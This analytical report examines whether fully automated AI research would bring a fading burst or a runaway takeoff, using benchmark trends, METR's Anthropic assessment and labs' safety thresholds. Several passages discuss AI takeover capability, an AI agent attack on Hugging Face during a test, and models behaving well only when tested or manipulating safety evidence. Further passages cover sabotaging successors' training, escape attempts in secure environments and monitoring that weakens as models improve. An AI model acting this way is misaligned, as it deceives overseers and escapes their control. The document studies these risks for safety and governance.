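The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to this index and three other measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper then checked how well each curve, fitted to earlier data, predicted the next six months.

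Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the others. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This looks more like the effect of a new method than of a feedback loop, which would keep making the line steeper. But several curves that keep getting steeper also fit individual measures well, so the data can't rule out a feedback loop.

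All three measures rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could easily go undetected.

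METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, its estimate of recent growth was much higher, at roughly tenfold a year according to *METR Time Horizons*. The post predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of computing budgets. If so, part of the faster trend came from companies shifting computing power to reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing indefinitely.

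The tasks have since become too short for the best models. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore can't be used to distinguish a fade from an acceleration when the difference would matter most.

Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would be hard to convert into r. An AI system that became reliable at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, although its software would have improved by only a finite amount. The time horizon can therefore accelerate while r is below 1.

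### High automation without faster research

Anthropic's index of automated research measures how much of the company's research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by its own models. This share can rise quickly whether r is high or low. A rising share adds research labour and probably speeds up progress, but it can't go above 100%. The index can show how close a company is to full automation, but not what will happen afterwards.

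The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar distinction that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He argued that AI already contributes a great deal to research, but that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of how often its models finish real research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026 and similar in July alone. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that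 to fully explain it.

The OpenAI data are a good reason to doubt that high benchmark scores mean research can run without people, but they are weaker evidence that research hasn't sped up. Employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would keep the success rate flat for tasks of the same length. Models that still need help can also save researchers a lot of time.

If Naam measures the strength of the loop the same way Cunningham and colleagues do, his estimate corresponds to a product of about 0.1 to 0.2, compared with the 0.3 to 0.6 calculated earlier from reports by Anthropic's engineers. Both ranges are below the threshold, but neither is an estimate of r after full automation.

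Counts of code also lead people to confuse the amount of automation with the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but as Kwa (2026) points out, this doesn't mean they did 8 times as much research.

### Anthropic's internal data

The newest and most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and had access to the scores of unreleased models and to data on training compute and headcount. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

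According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

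METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which removes one common source of error. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports two of METR's reasons for caution. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

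The result is hard to reconcile with Naam's scepticism about the pace, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks. But it compares the average pace in two periods, and the test requires a trend within the second period. The blogger thezvi expects rapid acceleration, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate. The case for a lasting change depends on the unreleased models, of which only three are recent.

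A year at this pace would still be evidence about r. If computing power accounts for half of AI progress and kept growing as before, a 1.9-fold overall speedup means software improved 2.8 times as fast as before. After a year, software would be about seven doublings ahead of the old trend. With the example's β of 0.5, further improvements would be so much harder to find that AI's contribution to research would have to grow 12-fold during the year just to keep the pace steady.

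Nothing in the published evidence suggests such a large increase. If the 1.9-fold speedup is real, either the difficulty of finding improvements rises more slowly than the example assumes (a higher r), or much of the gain came from one-off advances. But METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were only 1.3-fold. In that case, AI's contribution would have to grow only 2.3-fold, which fits an r of 0.6 much more easily.

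## What a temporary speedup means for safety and governance

The case for worrying about a burst below the threshold is mainly about timing. The burst begins when AI systems already match expert researchers. Most of the gain then arrives within months, while companies and governments may need months or years to respond to new risks. AI could therefore develop dangerous capabilities before anyone has safeguards ready. This argument doesn't require r to be above 1, but some of its steps are better supported than others.

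### Could dangerous capabilities arrive before safeguards?

Full automation of AI research guarantees expert ability only in that field, so the automated researchers could still be poor at biology or persuasion. Some dangerous skills will probably arrive before full automation, though. In August 2026, when people still directed most AI research, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. A temporary speedup would start from systems at least as capable as Astra.

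How quickly the gain arrives depends on computing power and on the corrections for earlier automation and the limits of software. The next table gives a new calculation of the years of AI progress since full automation.

| Case | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The example, constant computing power | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
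| The example, growing computing power | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Both corrections, constant computing power | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Both corrections, growing computing power | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

In the original example with constant computing power, more than two-thirds of the first year's gain comes in the first six months. But with both corrections and no new chips, AI never gets more than about two months ahead of the old trend. The argument therefore holds only if computing power grows or the initial speedup is large.

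Recent events give some idea of how fast companies respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. By mid-November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had cut its training systems off from the internet and begun monitoring every internal use of models with tools. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risks of training or releasing a model are acceptable. In late September, it was still working on a framework for them, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

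These changes took about four months, which is fast for a large organisation. In the example with growing computing power, AI would make 1.1 years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. A company that took as long to react would have safeguards designed for much weaker systems.

Companies can respond faster by pausing training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In the example with constant computing power, the first six weeks after full automation bring three doublings of software, while six weeks a year later bring less than one. A six-week pause therefore holds back much more progress if it comes early.

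Governments are slower, and neither of two proposals from AI company leaders was law when reported. In December 2026, InfoCom reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, without settling how anyone would enforce them or what governments would do. At about the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a five-part plan for legislation, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *AI #197*).

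The last step is the hardest to test, because nobody knows how capable AI must be to cause a catastrophe. Greenblatt and Mallen consider the extreme case of an AI system that could take over, meaning it would have more than a 25% chance of success if nobody else had powerful AI. They ask whether a company could build such a system before AI had raised the production of computing power more than tenfold above its existing trend.

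Such a build-out would warn the world, because it would show everyone how powerful AI had become and new chip factories take a long time to build. It would also give some influence to suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers depend on. A burst inside one company's data centres would do none of this. Greenblatt and Mallen think a one-time acceleration without an explosion might be enough to produce such a system.

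They estimate that if AI that surpasses top human experts arrives before 2040, there is a 75% chance that a company could skip the build-out and a 60% chance that one would. These figures cover several routes, including a full software explosion, which Greenblatt separately considered about 50% likely to be feasible. They give no figure for a temporary speedup alone and expected to revise their estimates.

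One commenter objected that the definition of takeover-capable AI might include today's AI, because a country that was the only one able to develop AI would have good odds of dominating the rest. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic and suggested that AI instead count as takeover-capable once plausible interventions on human institutions within a few months could no longer prevent a takeover. By that standard, whether an AI is takeover-capable depends partly on how quickly institutions can respond.

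### How long a head start lasts

Greenblatt expects full automation to make competition between AI companies more predictable. Companies now differ in the talent of their researchers. Once AI systems do the research, labour becomes similar across companies, so a lasting lead depends on having more computing power.

Suppose two companies have equal computing power and follow the same path six months apart, so the first company's lead rests on timing alone. Before automation, that lead is worth two doublings of software. By the time the second company automates its research, the first has had six months at the faster pace, so its lead is worth more than two doublings.

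| Months after the second company automates | Lead with constant computing power (doublings) | Lead with growing computing power (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Long run | Approaches 0 | Approaches 5 |

The second company stays six months behind throughout, but the first company's lead in doublings changes a great deal. With constant computing power, the lead grows from two doublings to a peak of 8.4, then shrinks as both companies slow down. It returns to two doublings about 16 months after the second company automates. If computing power keeps growing, the lead settles at five doublings, because progress stays 2.5 times as fast as before. Lowering f to 4 reduces the peak with constant computing power to 5.4 doublings.

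More computing power can overcome a head start. If twice the chips run twice as many automated researchers and experiments, software at a given level improves 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. If both companies' supplies of chips stay constant, a rival with twice as many as the leader would then catch up about a year after automating its own research. Eventually its software would be eight times as good as the leader's. This agrees with Greenblatt's claim, although the model assumes that both companies use their chips equally well.

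The leader can try to use its software advantage to get more chips before the lead fades. At its peak, a lead of 8.4 doublings lets the leader train a given model with about a nineteenth of the computing power its rival needs. It can therefore earn more from each chip and offer to pay more for it. Greenblatt suggests that investors might press a trailing company to sell its computing power to the leader, and that the deal could include influence or a share of the profits to win over the trailing company's managers. He suspects that companies far behind would struggle to keep an advantage in computing power. He adds that in the most extreme case, the leading company or its AI systems might take over the world.

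In the example, the leader has a little under a year to do this after automating its own research, because its lead halves within five months of the second company automating. That is enough time to rent or buy existing chips but probably not to build factories. If the leader doubled its share of the available computing power, its temporary lead could become a lasting one.

The lead could be smaller than calculated here because companies learn from each other's published research, employees change jobs, and a rival could steal the leader's model. Theft would be especially damaging early on, when a stolen automated researcher would save the rival the most months of work.

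### Whether safety research can keep up

Automated researchers may be less useful for making AI safer than for making it more capable, because safety improvements can be harder to detect with tests, especially if a model has learned to behave well when tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems may do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and may be capable of manipulating the evidence. Anthropic therefore calls for very high standards of proof at that stage.

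OpenAI found that monitoring also gets harder as models become more capable, InfoCom reports. Some safety work, such as outside reviews and decisions that people insist on making themselves, has to run at human speed. If people still did a third of the work, safety research could become at most three times as fast, while capability research in the example starts at eight times its old pace.

A company can also assign its automated researchers to safety. OpenAI already does this on a smaller scale by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its secure test environments. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour.

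With p = 0.3, moving half of the automated researchers from capabilities to safety slows capability research by only 19%. Moving half of the experiment compute as well brings the total slowdown to 34%. Monitoring would also slow research modestly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If this left a sixth less computing power for everything else, research in the example would slow by about 10%.

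A company with a head start of a few months could take all of these measures and still be ahead. The effect of extra labour on safety is less clear. If safety research benefits from it as much as capability research does, the two can speed up together. But if people can't tell good safety results from bad ones, a thousand times as many researchers may mostly produce more results that nobody can rely on.

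### Which company thresholds the example would cross

Three leading companies have written thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates AI research. Some depend on what AI systems can do, and others on how fast AI improves or for how long. A temporary speedup can cross the capability thresholds without crossing those based on speed or duration.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, gives two ways to reach its threshold. One is that its models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" that plausibly comes from automated research. Anthropic must observe or expect AI to progress at least twice as fast as it would without a significant contribution from AI, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic (2026) clarified in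 April that the acceleration refers to overall AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean researchers' productivity.

The example meets the first condition immediately, unless the automated researchers are still too expensive to run. Whether it meets the second depends on computing power, since the first year brings 2.6 years of progress if computing power keeps growing but only 1.5 if it doesn't. An observer who knew that r was 0.6 would also expect the acceleration to fade, which conflicts with the requirement that the trend point to further acceleration.

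Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. The acceleration threshold applies when the use of a model has made AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past. The framework gives no figure or minimum duration for this speedup. The automation threshold applies when AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google recommends stronger protection against theft at the automation threshold, because a thief with enough chips could soon build much more powerful systems.

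The example would probably cross both. However, Google requires its main capability assessment only before a new model's first external release, and much of a burst could happen before any release. Google also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use but not for further development. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

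OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must have them during development as well. Under the April 2025 version, AI self-improvement is Critical if a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months.

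The example's systems might become superhuman research scientists within the first year, but they would not meet the condition on pace. AI progress starts at four times its old pace with constant computing power and at 4.5 times with growing computing power, so it never reaches five times. Even counting only software, the pace stays above five times the baseline for less than two months with constant computing power and less than three months with growing computing power.

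| Threshold | What it depends on | Would the example cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacing researchers | Level of automation and cost | Yes, if the cost is low enough |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Twice the usual pace, and likely to rise further | Only partly, because the pace fades |
| Google, acceleration | A substantially faster pace | Probably |
| Google, automation | Level of automation and cost | Yes, if the cost is low enough |
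| OpenAI, superhuman research scientist | Level of ability | Perhaps within the first year |
| OpenAI, new generations of models | Five times the pace for several months | No |

These rules may change soon. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation, but by August it was rewriting the framework, Constantin reported. OpenAI later proposed shared limits that would require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. It favours measuring capability by combining perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers perplexity hard to compare between companies and thinks it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

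Limits of this kind would work for a burst that fades, because they don't depend on its pace, but companies would reach them more often. If the limits were a year of ordinary AI progress apart, a company in the example with growing computing power would reach the first after three and a half months and the second about five months later. It would have only those five months between limits, rather than a year, to prepare its evidence for the second.

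Anthropic's acceleration threshold has had an effect before full automation. In early November 2026, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). A revised filing on 10 November treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo. The Playtech article attributes the change to a new assessment of what coming models might do, made without evidence that AI can already improve itself unaided.

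A rule that includes expected acceleration can thus give an early warning, even though Anthropic's models led only about a quarter of its research in August. But the company now commits to less after such a warning than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

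### Reasons to be less concerned

A speedup below the threshold runs out. With constant computing power, the total gain in the example is worth less than two years of AI progress, spread over 19 months. The slowdown also gives institutions more time to adapt, because the first year's worth of progress takes about five and a half months and the second takes more than sixteen months.

The slowdown is reassuring only if computing power stops growing. If it keeps growing, the second year's worth of progress takes about five months, and the time for each later year's worth settles at about seven months. Existing systems also remain as capable as they were when progress slows. Safeguards designed with more time in the second year would come too late to prevent harm that those systems could do in the first.

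Tom Reed (2026) makes a different objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. Reed argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI systems confined to a data centre would aim for higher test scores, so they might seem to approach superintelligence while learning little that works outside the data centre.

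Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, while for most other tasks it contains only descriptions and advice. He notes that Claude writes well about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help with tasks for which the data don't exist.

He doubts that simulations could fill the gap. Automated researchers couldn't tell whether a system was improving at a task they didn't understand themselves. Even in programming, he reports, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test. Some information doesn't exist until customers or voters choose, so nobody could simulate it in advance. AI would therefore have to learn most skills through use in the real economy, which takes time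 and makes its progress visible.

If Reed is right, converting software gains into years of AI progress overstates the progress in most occupations. A company might finish its speedup with AI systems that are excellent at programming and research but still couldn't run a large business or develop a cure for Alzheimer's. Reed concludes that AI policy's growing focus on automated research inside companies may be misplaced, and that organisations with valuable data have more power than they realise. He says some of his claims are partly guesses, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible.

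His argument does less to rule out the dangers closest to AI research. An AI system can practise hacking inside a data centre and check whether it worked, and it can do the same with much of mathematics. In December 2026, the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid switch to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography. Mowshowitz responded by warning that AI will gain capabilities people haven't considered in advance.

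Sabotage inside an AI company wouldn't require broad experience of the world either. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be greatest in major AI companies, where AI systems could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Automated AI research would first improve the skills needed to do this. We therefore think Reed's objection gives good reason to consider a sudden transformation of the economy much less likely, but less reason to discount cyberattacks and loss of control within AI companies.

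### Why a faded burst is not proof of safety

If AI took over AI research and progress sped up for a few months and then slowed, this would show that the software feedback loop had been too weak to explode with one set of methods and one supply of chips. Progress could still accelerate later, because feedback loops through chip design and revenue take longer to start and would add to the software loop. Many people would probably conclude from the slowdown that the warnings had been wrong.

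A new method could also start a takeoff after a temporary speedup has faded. Nesov, who thinks that automated research might at first bring no speedup, still puts the chance of a takeoff by 2032 or 2033 at 50%. He expects it to begin if someone finds a way for AI to learn deep skills quickly, which could happen at any time. A temporary speedup would leave behind a large automated workforce that could look for such a method.

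Outsiders might also mistake a deliberate slowdown for a natural one. OpenAI has held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and says its new safety requirements slow releases. Anyone who sees only released models could think the speedup was fading while research inside the company continued at full speed. Even a pause in training is weak evidence about r, because progress could resume at the old pace afterwards.

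Companies can also misjudge their own pace. *ИИ начал помогать создавать собственных преемников*, an article on the Russian news site Life.ru, reports that Anthropic admitted to investors that it had not always noticed in time that its own research was speeding up. A company that lifted its safeguards because progress seemed to slow could be wrong about the slowdown, and its systems would be more capable than before. It would be safer to tie safeguards to what the systems can do and keep them in place until there is evidence that the systems are safe.
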